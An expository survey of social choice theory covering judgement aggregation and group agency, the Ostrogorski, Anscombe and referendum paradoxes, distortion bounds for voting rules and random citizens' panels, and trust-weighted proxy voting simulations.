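Both procedures need an agreed list of premises, and List and Pettit admit that people may disagree about what belongs on it. A resident who is sure the town shouldn't repair its roads may treat that as a reason to doubt that the money is available. The premise-based procedure also gives members a reason to lie. The judge who thinks the contract was valid but wants the defendant to go free can vote that it was invalid. That vote removes the majority for a valid contract, and the verdict is then the same as in a direct vote on liability.

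### Does a consistent group have judgements of its own?

Most groups don't answer all their questions on the same day. Pettit imagines a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes, in June to raise defence spending, and in September whether to raise other spending. Suppose that it can't borrow and that three members vote on each question:

| Member | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
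|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's plan is consistent, but the party ends up promising more of both kinds of spending without new taxes. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't keep doing this, because it won't achieve its purpose and nobody will take it seriously. It could occasionally drop an earlier promise, but if it did so every time, its promises would be worthless. It must therefore often let past decisions settle new questions, so in September the party should reject more spending even though two of its three members want it.

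Pettit and List conclude that such a group has judgements of its own and can count as an agent. Pettit thinks that whether something has beliefs and intentions depends on whether it forms, revises and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. A well-run party can do this. A group's judgements can also differ sharply from its members', as when the workers' company accepts a pay sacrifice that every worker rejects.

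In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit hold that a group's judgements depend entirely on its members, so they don't require a collective consciousness. But the group's answer to one question depends on the members' answers to many questions, so counting the members who agree with that answer isn't enough to predict it.

Critics accept the mathematics and dispute what follows from it. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that a group decision that breaks systematicity can still be explained in terms of individuals. The workers' decision, for example, is easy to explain from their votes on the three conditions and the rule they used. They also studied an international regulatory board and found that it could depart from each of List and Pettit's conditions in ways that the behaviour of individual members explains. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation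 results really reveal about group agency?*, also denies that these results show a kind of agency that we can't reduce to individuals.

List and Pettit can reply that their 2011 book describes the autonomy of groups as a matter of what we can know, not of what exists. In their view, individuals determine everything, but the connection is so complicated that we often do better to treat the group as an agent. Alexander and Morley respond that this makes the claim much less interesting, because "irreducible" has traditionally meant more than "hard to work out".

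Members may also vote strategically. If they adjust their votes on the premises to get the conclusion they want, the group's answers will be consistent, but only because members arranged them that way.

The argument about agency also affects who is accountable for a decision. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe Pettit as personifying political communities, so that the group as a whole, rather than its individual members, is accountable for reasoned choices. That seems more natural for a party that publishes a manifesto than for an electorate, which has not agreed to be consistent. An electorate can vote for lower taxes one year and higher spending the next, and the government then has to decide which of the two votes to go against.

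The weaker conclusion seems secure. A group that has to stay consistent can't always follow its members' majorities question by question.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Political parties combine issues even when there is no logical connection between them. Suppose two parties, Green and Orange, take opposite positions on three issues. Each of five voters supports the party they agree with on most issues. The table shows which party's position each voter prefers on each issue.

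| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Transport | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| 2 | Orange | Green | Orange | Orange |
| 3 | Orange | Orange | Green | Orange |
| 4 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 5 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Majority | Green | Green | Green | Orange |

Orange wins the election by three votes to two, but on every issue a majority prefers Green's position. This is *Ostrogorski's paradox*, named after the Russian political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives a version with three government posts instead of three issues. One party wins every post if voters fill them separately, but the other party wins if voters have to choose a single-party government.

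The table also contains a hidden majority cycle. If a new party copies Orange but adopts Green's position on transport, it beats Orange by three to two, since the two differ only on transport. A second new party that also adopts Green's position on schools beats the first. Green beats this second party, but Orange beats Green.

Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give the general reason. If a platform takes the less popular side on any issue, a majority prefers the same platform with just that position changed. So with an odd number of voters who care equally about every issue, only the platform that takes the majority's side on everything can be a Condorcet winner. If any other platform beats it, as Orange does here, there is no Condorcet winner.

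Checking for this can be very hard when there are many issues, because each added issue doubles the number of platforms. Baharav and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They see a benefit in this difficulty, because an opponent would also struggle to find the platform that could win.

### Anscombe's paradox

Now let the same five people vote on each issue directly. Green's position wins every time.

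| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Transport | Issues lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Won | Lost | Lost | 2 |
| 2 | Lost | Won | Lost | 2 |
| 3 | Lost | Lost | Won | 2 |
| 4 | Won | Won | Won | 0 |
| 5 | Won | Won | Won | 0 |

Three of the five voters lose on two of the three issues. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976 how a majority of voters can be in the minority on a majority of issues. If the group then voted on the three decisions as a package, it would reject them.

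Anscombe's paradox can't happen if the winning sides, averaged across the issues, contain at least three-quarters of the voters. This is Wagner's rule of three-fourths. His later paper, *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (Wagner, 1984), gives a precise condition for ruling out the paradox that includes this rule.

The proof is by counting. A table like the one above, with N voters and K issues, has N × K cells. If more than half the voters lose on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of the cells are marked "lost", so the winning sides average less than three-quarters of the voters. In the example, six of the 15 cells are losses, so the average majority is 60 per cent.

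The threshold can't be much lower, because the paradox can occur when the average majority is about 74.5 per cent. This happens if 51 of 101 voters each lose on 51 of 101 issues and the losses are spread as evenly as possible over the issues.

Wagner's general result replaces the two halves with any fractions α and β. If the average majority is at least 1 − αβ, then no more than a fraction β of voters can lose on more than a fraction α of the issues. For example, the average majority has to be at least five-sixths to guarantee that at most a third of voters lose on more than half the issues.

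When the paradox does occur, a compromise is available. Suppose the five voters adopt Green's positions on taxes and schools but Orange's on transport. Voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each get their way on two issues, so the package passes by four to one. In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) studied how far such compromises must depart from the majority's positions. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that there is always a package that agrees with the majority on more than half the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents, and they found an efficient way to compute one.

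This guarantee assumes that all issues matter equally to each voter. Baharav and colleagues extended it to issues of unequal importance, provided voters agree on how much each one matters. When voters disagree about importance, every package that survives a final vote may be very far from the majority's positions.

It isn't obvious that the group should want the compromise. If every loss counts equally, Green's package does best, with six losses, compared with seven for the compromise and nine for Orange's platform. This fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result, since the stakes are equal and each issue is a choice between two options. Anscombe's paradox concerns how the losses are distributed. Under Green's package, voters 4 and 5 get everything they want, and the other three share all the losses.

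### The referendum paradox

Dividing voters into districts can reverse a majority on a single question. Suppose nine voters in three districts elect a parliament that will vote on a bill, and each representative votes the way most people in their district want.

| District | Voters for the bill | Voters against | Representative's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | For |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | For |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Against |
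| Total | 4 | 5 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

The bill passes in parliament but would lose a referendum by five votes to four, even though every representative voted the way most voters in their district wanted. This is called the *referendum paradox*. In the same way, a party can win most of the seats with fewer votes than its rival, as has happened in real elections.

With more and larger districts, the winning side needs an even smaller share of the votes. It needs just over half the votes in just over half the districts, and none elsewhere. If there are 2*m* + 1 districts with 2*n* + 1 voters each, a side can win with as few as (*m* + 1)(*n* + 1) votes.

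| Districts | Voters in each | Votes needed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 of 9 | 44.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 9 of 25 | 36.0% |
| 101 | 1,001 | 25,551 of 101,101 | 25.3% |

As the number of districts and the number of voters in each grow, the smallest share of the vote that can win a majority of districts approaches a quarter, because a side needs just over half the votes in just over half the districts. Wagner's rule uses the same counting, with issues in place of districts. A side with at least three-quarters of the votes therefore can't lose a majority of equal-sized districts.

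If districts differ in size, a party can win a majority of seats with less than a quarter of the votes. With two districts of three voters and one of 93, four votes out of 99 can win two of the three seats. These are extreme cases, and it takes other tests to establish whether somebody has drawn a real map to favour one party.

### What separate votes would change

Voting on each issue separately would remove Ostrogorski's paradox, since the majority's position would win on every issue. It would remove the referendum paradox only if the country also counted all the votes together. If each district still had one vote, a quarter of the voters could decide an issue.

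Separate votes can also create Anscombe's paradox. The first three voters in the example each get their way on two of the three issues under Orange's platform, but on only one when the group votes issue by issue. A legislature could reduce this risk by voting on the final package and looking for a compromise if it fails, but the compromise would overrule the majority on at least one issue.

If the issues are connected, separate votes can also produce a discursive dilemma. Even when they aren't, the winning combination may be one that nobody chose. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied this problem in elections where people vote for several offices at once. It can happen with only three voters. If each votes for a different one of three projects and against the other two, every project fails by two votes to one, although nobody voted against all three. If each instead votes for two because the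 town can afford only two, and each leaves out a different one, all three pass.

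## Bounds on the loss when a few decide for many

The theorems about majorities show whether a decision matches the group's wishes, but not how much the group loses when it doesn't. That loss may be very small. In 2006 the computer scientists Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a measure of it called *distortion*. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed.

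The standard here is social cost. In the metric version of the theory, people and options are points in a space, and an option costs each person the distance between them. Everyone ranks the options from nearest to furthest. A voting rule sees only the rankings, and many different arrangements of the points could lie behind the same ballots. The distortion of a rule is its worst case over all of them:

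distortion = highest possible value of (social cost of chosen option ÷ social cost of best option)

A rule with a distortion of 1 would always find the best option.

### A close vote between two options

Suppose options A and B are one unit apart. Of 100 voters, 51 stand almost midway between them but slightly nearer A, and 49 stand at B. The majority elects A, although the voters' total distance from A is about 51 × 0.5 + 49 × 1 = 74.5, roughly 2.9 times their total distance from B, which is about 25.5. This can't be seen from the ballots, which would be the same if 51 voters stood at A and 49 stood almost midway but slightly nearer B. In that case, A would be by far the better choice.

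In a majority vote between two options, the winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times the loser's. Suppose A beats B and the two are one unit apart. A's supporters are nearer to A than to B, so each of them is at least half a unit from B. They make up at least half of the *n* voters, so B's total distance is at least *n*/4. Switching from B to A adds no distance for A's supporters, and by the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) it adds at most one unit for each of B's supporters. They are at most half the voters, so A's total exceeds B's by at most *n*/2, which is no more than twice B's total. The same argument works for a Condorcet winner against any rival, so its total distance can be up to three times that of the best option, but never more.

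### The best voting rules

Some familiar voting rules do much worse when there are more options. Suppose nine of ten options stand almost at the same point and evenly split nearly 90 per cent of the first choices. The tenth wins a plurality vote with just over 10 per cent. If its supporters stand midway between it and the cluster, and everyone else stands at the cluster, the voters' total distance from the winner is about 19 times their total distance from any of the other nine.

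| Rule | Distortion with *m* options |
|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices wins) | 2*m* − 1 |
| Borda count | 2*m* − 1 |
| Copeland (whoever wins the most one-to-one votes) | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 |
| One ballot picked at random | 3 |

These figures come from Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. No rule that avoids chance can guarantee better than 3, because when voters split evenly between A and B, their total distance from whichever one the rule picks may be three times their total distance from the other. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) that some rule achieves 3 for any number of options. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point per first choice, and the voters take turns removing a point from the option they like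 least among those with points left. The last option to run out of points wins. In the earlier example where x has 34 first choices and y and z have 33 each, Plurality Veto elects y, the Condorcet winner.

Choosing by lottery reduces the loss. When voters split evenly between A and B, the expected result of a coin toss is only twice as bad as the best choice, as Shah (2026) notes in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. Researchers once conjectured that some lottery could guarantee a distortion of 2 in every election, but later work showed that none can guarantee less than 2.11264. Moses Charikar and colleagues found the first lottery below 3, with a distortion of 2.753, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023). Others lowered this to 2.5 in August 2026, and Shah lowered it to 2.1441. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) then reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules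 on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, about 0.012 above the lower bound.

Their rule builds on *stable lotteries*. A lottery is stable if, for every rival option, a random voter prefers the rival to all *k* options drawn from the lottery with a probability of at most 1/(*k* + 1). In the ducks' majority cycle, the lottery gives each option a one-in-three chance. With *k* = 2, the distortion is already 7/3.

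Worst-case bounds are an unreliable basis for choosing between voting rules. Picking one ballot at random has a worst-case distortion of 3, against 5 for Copeland, but few people would believe it is the better rule in a real election. Goyal and Sarmasarkar model voters who sometimes make mistakes, more often when two options are almost equally far from them. In one version of their model, Copeland's distortion is at most 2 in large elections, while a random ballot's grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Plurality Veto's distortion also grows as options are added.

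### Candidates from among the voters

In the vote between A and B, nobody lived near A. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *Of the People*, studied elections in which the two candidates are themselves random members of the electorate. When everyone lies on a line, the expected distortion of majority rule falls from 3 to at most 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. The worst case has about half the voters at the left end, 29 per cent just right of centre and 21 per cent at the right end. A candidate from the right end then beats one from the left end, despite a total distance from the voters 1.83 times as great, but that contest comes up only about a fifth of the time. Moving more voters to the right end would make the contest more common but lower that ratio.

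In more complicated spaces, the worst case is between 1.5 and just under 2. If both candidates come from some other population, the worst case is 2 even on a line. The same three researchers studied elections with more than two candidates in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017). With candidates drawn from the voters, the Borda count's expected distortion stays below a fixed limit however many run, but plurality's doesn't, even though the two rules tie in the table above.

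### A panel in place of everyone

In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) study a panel of *k* people that decides for a population of *n*. They assume the panel picks the option with the lowest total cost to its own members, and compare that option with the one that is best for the whole population.

This assumption gives a panel an advantage over an ordinary electorate, because the panel takes account of how strongly its members feel. If five of the 100 voters above form a random panel and minimise their total cost, they choose B about 97 per cent of the time, since one member who lives at B outweighs four who barely care. If the same five take a majority vote, they choose A about 52 per cent of the time. The results below therefore measure only the harm of leaving people out, as decision error does. A panel that votes by a rule with a distortion of 3 can get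 close to 3, but the theory doesn't guarantee anything better. Discussion in very small groups may reduce the distortion. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) models groups of three or four people who pool the strength of their preferences before ranking the options, and this brings Copeland's distortion below 3.

A panel that somebody picks without a lottery can do very badly. Suppose an official chooses ten people out of 1,000, all equally unlike one another, so that no ten look more representative than any other ten. The two options might then be as follows:

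| | Distance from each panel member | Distance from each of the other 990 | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | just under 3 | just under 5 | about 4,980 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1,020 |

The panel chooses A, which costs 4.9 times as much as B. As the panel shrinks relative to the population, the ratio approaches 5. Choosing the panel by lottery would almost certainly have avoided this, because the panel would have chosen B if even one member had come from outside these ten.

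Caragiannis and colleagues proved that any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat has an expected distortion of at most 3 − 2*k*/*n*, measured against the option that is best for the whole population.

1. The panel's choice costs its members no more in total than the best option would, or they would have picked the best option.
2. A person outside the panel is no further from the panel's choice than their distance to the best option plus the gap between the two options.
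3. That gap is no more than any panel member's distance to one option plus their distance to the other. Averaging over the panel and using step 1, the gap is at most twice the members' average distance to the best option.
4. Adding everyone up, the social cost of the panel's choice is at most the social cost of the best option plus 2(*n* − *k*) times the panel's average distance to the best option.
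5. Because everyone has the same chance of a seat, the panel's average distance to the best option is expected to equal the population's, which is the best option's social cost divided by *n*. Substituting this gives 3 − 2*k*/*n*.

The lottery matters only in step 5. The official's ten people were on average 3 units from the best option, compared with 1.02 for the population.

Equal chances alone don't guarantee a distortion much below 3. Suppose half a town lives at each end of a road, and a coin toss puts everyone from one end on the panel. Everybody has an even chance of a seat and half the town takes part, yet the expected distortion can be close to 2. A *uniform* lottery, in which every panel of a given size is equally likely, does much better. Whatever the size of the population, its expected distortion is at most 1 + ε if the panel has on the order of ln(*m*/ε)/ε² members, where *m*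 is the number of options.

The reason is the same as for opinion polls. Take any option that is clearly worse than the best one. The panel picks it only if the people drawn happen to lean towards it, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the panel grows, whether they come from a town or a continent. Each added option is one more way to go wrong, but because the risk falls so fast, a slightly larger panel makes up for it. (Extremely bad options need a separate argument, which shows that few people can be anywhere near preferring them.)

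The constants in the proof give these panel sizes:

| Expected cost at most | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the best | 72 | 93 | 120 |
| 1.5 times the best | 318 | 399 | 516 |
| 1.1 times the best | 9,957 | 11,970 | 14,847 |

A citizens' assembly of about 100 people therefore has a proven guarantee of roughly 2. It probably does better, since the proof isn't designed to find the smallest sufficient panel. But Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that the required size must grow at about this rate as ε shrinks, so halving the tolerated loss takes roughly four times as many people.

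This formula is useless when the number of options is infinite, as it can be for a budget. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the number of options with the number of projects that share the money. The panel size then grows in proportion to the number of projects, provided that people's dissatisfaction changes smoothly with the budget.

### Bad draws

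A small expected loss doesn't rule out a very large one in a particular draw. If ten people out of 1,000 live at A and the rest live at B, a uniform lottery for a ten-seat panel could pick exactly those ten, and the total loss from their choice would be 99 times that of the best option. This risk is negligible in practice, because the chance that A's supporters get even a majority of the seats is about three in 100 billion. Less extreme unrepresentative draws are more likely, especially on small panels.

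*Fair Greedy Capture*, a method by Ebadian and Micha, rules out the worst draws. It grows a circle around every person at the same speed until some circle contains *n*/*k* people. It gives a seat to one of them at random and sets the whole group aside. It repeats this with the people who remain and fills any leftover seats by a further lottery. Everyone still has the same chance of a seat. In the example, each group has 100 people, so the ten at A can win at most one seat.

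Caragiannis and colleagues proved that every panel of three or more members this method can produce has a distortion of at most 127. This guarantee is weak, and the true worst case may be far lower. For panels of two, distortion has no fixed limit.

They also tried both methods on survey data from 32,561 Americans in 1994 and 2,498 Austrians in 2018. They measured the distance between people by traits such as sex, marital status and education, giving each trait a random weight. The options were the people themselves, so a panel in effect had to pick the most typical person. Average distortion fell towards 1 under both methods as panels grew to 40 members, but Fair Greedy Capture approached 1 with smaller panels and had fewer bad draws. The results are evidence about how samples behave, but the test involved no policy choices or opinions about them. Fair Greedy Capture requires knowing where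 everyone in the population stands, while a uniform lottery needs only a list of names.

### What the bounds take for granted

The first assumption is that costs are comparable between people. Shah points out that placing everyone in a single space puts all their costs on the same scale. This excludes some ordinary disagreements. In the flood-wall example with unequal stakes, the resident who wants $100,000 loses 400 under a budget of $0 and 200 under a budget of $50,000. A resident who wants $0 loses 0 and 50 under the same two budgets. The triangle inequality would limit the first resident's loss under a budget of $0 to 200 + 50 + 0 = 250. The actual loss is 400, so no arrangement of points fits these costs, and the limit of 3 doesn't apply. If both riverside residents wanted $50,000 and had ten times as much at stake as the others, the majority's choice of $0 would cause 6.7 times as much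 total loss as a budget of $50,000.

Relaxing the triangle inequality weakens the guarantees quickly. According to *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021), if a direct distance can be up to twice as long as a detour, the lower bound on distortion for non-random rules rises from 3 to 7. If we assume no distances at all, only that each person's benefits from all the options add up to the same total, the distortion of plurality grows with the square of the number of options, and no non-random rule improves on that growth rate.

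A distance seems to capture part of how people judge who represents them. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,727 people in Britain, over two surveys, which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. A single weighted distance predicted between 69 and 76 per cent of the choices of people it hadn't been fitted to, and a far more complicated model was only about two percentage points better. But some preferences were asymmetric, which a distance can't represent because it is the same in both directions. People who were very concerned about climate change strongly preferred members who shared their concern, while people who were fairly concerned didn't much mind a member who was more concerned than they were.

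Equal chances are also hard to achieve. Organisers usually invite a large random sample and then choose the panel from those who volunteer, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes these pools of volunteers as typically very skewed. The five-step proof still works, but it gives a weaker limit. If nobody is more than *r* times as likely as the average person to get a seat, the limit is about 1 + 2*r*, so it rises to about 5 when *r* is 2.

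Quotas for traits such as age and education are the usual remedy, but they help only with the traits they cover. Kalayci and colleagues drew panels of 40 from a pool of respondents to one of their surveys. With seven demographic quotas, about four seats would have had to go to different people for the panel to match the pool's concern about climate change, which was no better than with a plain lottery. Adding a quota for party made almost no difference. A direct quota for climate concern reduced the mismatch to between one and two seats.

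Finally, the model assumes that panel members decide according to the preferences they had before they met, although real panels meet partly so that members can change their minds. Brustle and colleagues add that a panel may not find the best option even for its own members, because time is short or some members bargain strategically. Their result for budgets allows for this. If the choice of a large enough random panel is up to 20 per cent worse for its members than their best option, it is up to about 20 per cent worse for the population than the population's best option.

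### Electing the better informed

A fair lottery gives no preference to people who know more, which could be a drawback when a question has a correct answer. In *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018) imagine voters whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 99 per cent. The average is 49.5 per cent, so by Condorcet's reasoning a majority vote of a very large population is almost certainly wrong. If households of five each send their best-informed member, the representatives are right 82.5 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote among many of them is almost certainly right.

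When each group of voters elects one representative, larger groups can find better representatives but elect fewer of them. Magdon-Ismail and Xia proved that if holding the vote costs the same however many representatives take part, the best group size stays below a fixed limit, however large the population. A country should then add representatives in proportion to its population, as the US House of Representatives roughly did until 1913. If each extra representative adds to the cost, the best number of representatives grows no faster than the logarithm of the population. Growth from a million people to a billion would then increase that number by at most about 50%.

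A random panel can stay the same size in both countries because it only has to pick an option within a chosen margin of the best one. In the fixed-cost model, adding representatives is worthwhile as long as it makes a mistake even slightly less likely.

All of this depends on people recognising who is well informed. If households choose at random, their representatives are right 49.5 per cent of the time, and the vote goes wrong as it did before. Assuming that people can recognise who is well informed is reasonable for a family settling one question, but less so for a district of 700,000 people whose representative will vote on hundreds. Magdon-Ismail and Xia warn that a group which picks its representative for competence on one favourite issue can get disastrous results on the others.

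## Simulations of voting power passed through networks of trust

When a vote is open to anyone, the people who take part may be few and unrepresentative. In 2004, Rodriguez and Steinbock proposed correcting for this by letting whoever is available decide, and giving extra weight to participants whom absent members trust. They tested the idea with a computer simulation. They also used the simulation to make a much stronger claim, that ordinary representation gets exponentially worse as the population grows relative to the number of representatives.

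### The 2004 model

The simulation gives each of 100 members an opinion between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. 0 can be read as extremely conservative and 1 as extremely liberal. Some members are active and the rest do not participate. Under ordinary representation, the group decision is the average opinion of the active members.

Members also have links to a few others. They trust people more if their opinions are similar:

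trust(p, q) = 1 − | opinion(p) − opinion(q) |

The model scales these numbers so that each member's trust adds up to one vote. Inactive members split their vote among their links in these proportions. If a vote reaches another inactive member, it moves on in the same way until it reaches someone active, who keeps it. An active member's *voting weight* is the number of votes they end up with, including their own. The decision is then a weighted average:

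weighted decision = sum of (voting weight × opinion) over active members ÷ number of all members

Rodriguez and Steinbock's example has four people. A and B are absent, and both have an opinion of 0.8. C (0.5) and D (0.9) are active. The average of all four opinions is 0.75, but C and D alone average 0.7, an error of 0.05. If A trusts only B, and B gives a quarter of their trust to C and three-quarters to D, then B passes on two votes, their own and A's. C ends up with 1.5 votes and D with 2.5. The weighted average is (1.5 × 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.75, the same as the average of all four.

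This works because B's opinion lies exactly three-quarters of the way from C's to D's. Rodriguez and Steinbock chose this split by hand as an illustration. Their trust formula gives a different one. B's trust is 0.7 in C and 0.9 in D, which scale to shares of about 44 and 56 per cent. C's weight is then 1.875 and D's is 2.125. The decision is 0.7125 and the error is 0.0375, only a quarter less than the original error.

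The formula passes too much of an absent member's vote to people who disagree with them. If an absent member with opinion *x* has links to a large random sample of the population, their vote goes to people whose average opinion is (1 + *x*)/3. If *x* is 1, that average is 0.67. If those people are also absent and have similar links, the next step lowers the average to 0.56, close to the 0.5 that would result from ignoring trust. How well the method works therefore depends mostly on whom people link to.

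In the simulation, weighting greatly reduced the decision error, especially when few members were active. The advantage was largest with about three links per member.

### Dynamically distributed democracy

*Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (Rodriguez and Watkins, 2009) developed the method further under the name *dynamically distributed democracy*. It is related to *liquid democracy*, in which each member either votes directly or passes their vote to another member, who may pass it on. The main difference is that dynamically distributed democracy can split a vote among several people. Members also don't have to decide in advance whether to delegate, because their links are used only when they don't vote.

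Rodriguez and Watkins simulated 1,000 networks of 100 citizens each. A few citizens attract many links, as in real social networks, and people are more likely to link to others with similar opinions. Each citizen takes part with a fixed probability. The votes then move as follows:

1. Every citizen starts with an equal share of the voting power, so that the total is 1.
2. Active citizens set aside all the power they hold, and it stops moving.
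3. Inactive citizens divide all the power they hold among their links in proportion to trust.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until active citizens have set aside nearly all of it.

If π*ᵢ* is the power that citizen *i* holds and *Aᵢⱼ* is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*, then after step 3

new π*ⱼ* = sum of π*ᵢ* × *Aᵢⱼ* over all inactive citizens *i*

Each citizen's shares add up to 1, so this step redistributes voting power without changing the total. *Propagational Proxy Voting* (Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle in a model where votes can flow to proposals as well as to people. The paper treats this model as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between states until it enters one it can't leave.

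Votes can get stuck, however. If two absent citizens link only to each other, their votes go back and forth forever.

Rodriguez and Watkins measured two kinds of error. The first is the decision error of the 2004 model. The second is how often the active citizens' majority differs from the majority of all 100 citizens, when everyone with an opinion below 0.5 votes no and everyone above 0.5 votes yes. By both measures, weighted votes followed the whole population more closely than unweighted votes as participation fell.

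A 2006 account of the method, *Social Decision Making with Multi-Relational Networks and Grammar-Based Particle Swarms*, reports a stronger result. In its simulations, any set of active voters, once weighted, ranks the options as if everyone had taken part. This can't hold in general, because no weighting can represent a view that no active member comes close to holding. In the four-person example, three-quarters of the error remains under the trust formula.

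### Does the error grow with the population?

The stronger claim is that the chance of an unrepresentative decision rises exponentially as a population grows relative to its representatives. The simulation didn't test this directly, because it kept the population at 100 and reduced the number of active members, who made the decisions.

If a lottery chooses the deciders, ordinary sampling theory gives the answer. With *k* deciders from a population of *N*, and opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average decision error is about

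0.23 × √(1/*k* − 1/*N*)

| Deciders | Population 100 | Population 10,000 | Population 293 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 535 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the group of deciders, as with the random panels that have proven limits on their losses. If Congress were a random sample of 535 Americans, its average opinion would typically differ from the public's by about 0.01, and the difference would be about the same if the population were ten times larger.

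The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deciders, so halving a small panel raises the error by about 40 per cent. On a graph, the curve gets steeper as the number of deciders approaches zero, which is easy to mistake for exponential growth.

The yes-or-no measure in the 2009 version is harder to score well on, because opinions are spread evenly around 0.5 and every vote in the simulation is therefore nearly tied. A majority of ten random citizens out of 100 would agree with the majority of all 100 only about 60 per cent of the time, and a majority of 50 would agree about 75 per cent of the time. The size of the population does matter on this measure. In a country of 293 million where everyone votes by tossing a coin, a majority of 535 random citizens would match the national majority barely more than half the time.

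But the gap between the two sides in such a country would typically be about 14,000 votes out of 293 million, so picking the wrong side would hardly depart from what people want. If the country is split 52 to 48, 535 people chosen at random pick the majority side about 82 per cent of the time. At 55 to 45, they pick it 99 per cent of the time. A larger population doesn't noticeably change either figure.

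### Deciders who are not a random sample

Members of Congress and people who attend town meetings aren't chosen by lottery. If legislators average 0.6 and the public averages 0.5, the error is 0.1 whatever the size of the country, and adding more legislators of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

The American statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any sample, random or not. If *n* people out of *N* take part,

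error = correlation between taking part and opinion × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × standard deviation of opinions

In a random sample, the correlation is typically about 1/√*N*. This cancels the effect of population size, so the figures in the table hardly change from left to right. Other methods of selection may not cancel it. For 535 people out of 293 million, the square root is about 740, so a correlation of only 0.0005 produces an error of about 0.11.

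Meng applied this to a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference, and the correlation between supporting him and reporting a preference was only about −0.005. But with that correlation, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

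If the population grows while the correlation and the number of participants stay the same, the error grows too, but as a square root rather than exponentially. Rodriguez and Steinbock's claim would then be partly right. However, it's not obvious why the correlation would stay the same. If the average legislator remains at 0.6 as the country grows, the error remains at 0.1 and the correlation shrinks.

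The better argument for their method is that it might correct a skewed turnout, which a larger turnout with the same skew can't do. Suppose half of 100 members have an opinion of 0.2 and half have 0.8, so the group's average is 0.5. Ten take part, but only one is from the 0.2 half. Their unweighted average is 0.74, an error of 0.24. If all the absent members pass their votes to participants who share their opinion, the one from the 0.2 half carries 50 votes and the error falls to zero.

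But if absent members have links to all ten participants and use the trust formula, the lone participant carries only about 13 votes, and the error is 0.22, hardly better than with no weighting. A full correction requires near-perfect matching, which gives one person half the community's votes.

### Voting through the nearest proxy

A simpler model gives each absent voter's whole vote to the active voter with the most similar opinion. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius et al., 2016) studied this rule, assuming that the active voters are a random sample from a very large population, and compared the result with what it would be if everyone voted.

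When the options lie on a line and the group decision is the median, proxies never make the outcome worse. The weighted median is always the opinion of the active voter closest to the population's median. Call this voter M. Everyone to the right of the population's median has either M or someone further right as their proxy, so M and the active voters to M's right carry at least half the votes. The same is true on the left, so M's opinion is the weighted median. The active voters could not do better by choosing any other member's opinion.

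Cohensius and colleagues proved that when opinions are spread symmetrically, the typical error with proxies falls at least in proportion to the number of active voters. Without proxies, it falls in proportion to the square root of that number. Going from 10 to 40 active voters therefore cuts the error to about a quarter with proxies, but only to about half without them.

Averaging is less reliable. In Rodriguez and Steinbock's four-person example, A and B would both choose D, whose opinion is nearest to theirs. The weighted average would be 0.8, which is 0.05 too high instead of 0.05 too low. Cohensius and colleagues give a case in which proxies introduce an error. Opinions in the population are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and three active voters hold opinions of 0.25, 0.25 and 1. Their plain average is 0.5, which is exactly right, but their weighted average is about 0.53. Proxies still help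 on average over many random samples when opinions are spread evenly.

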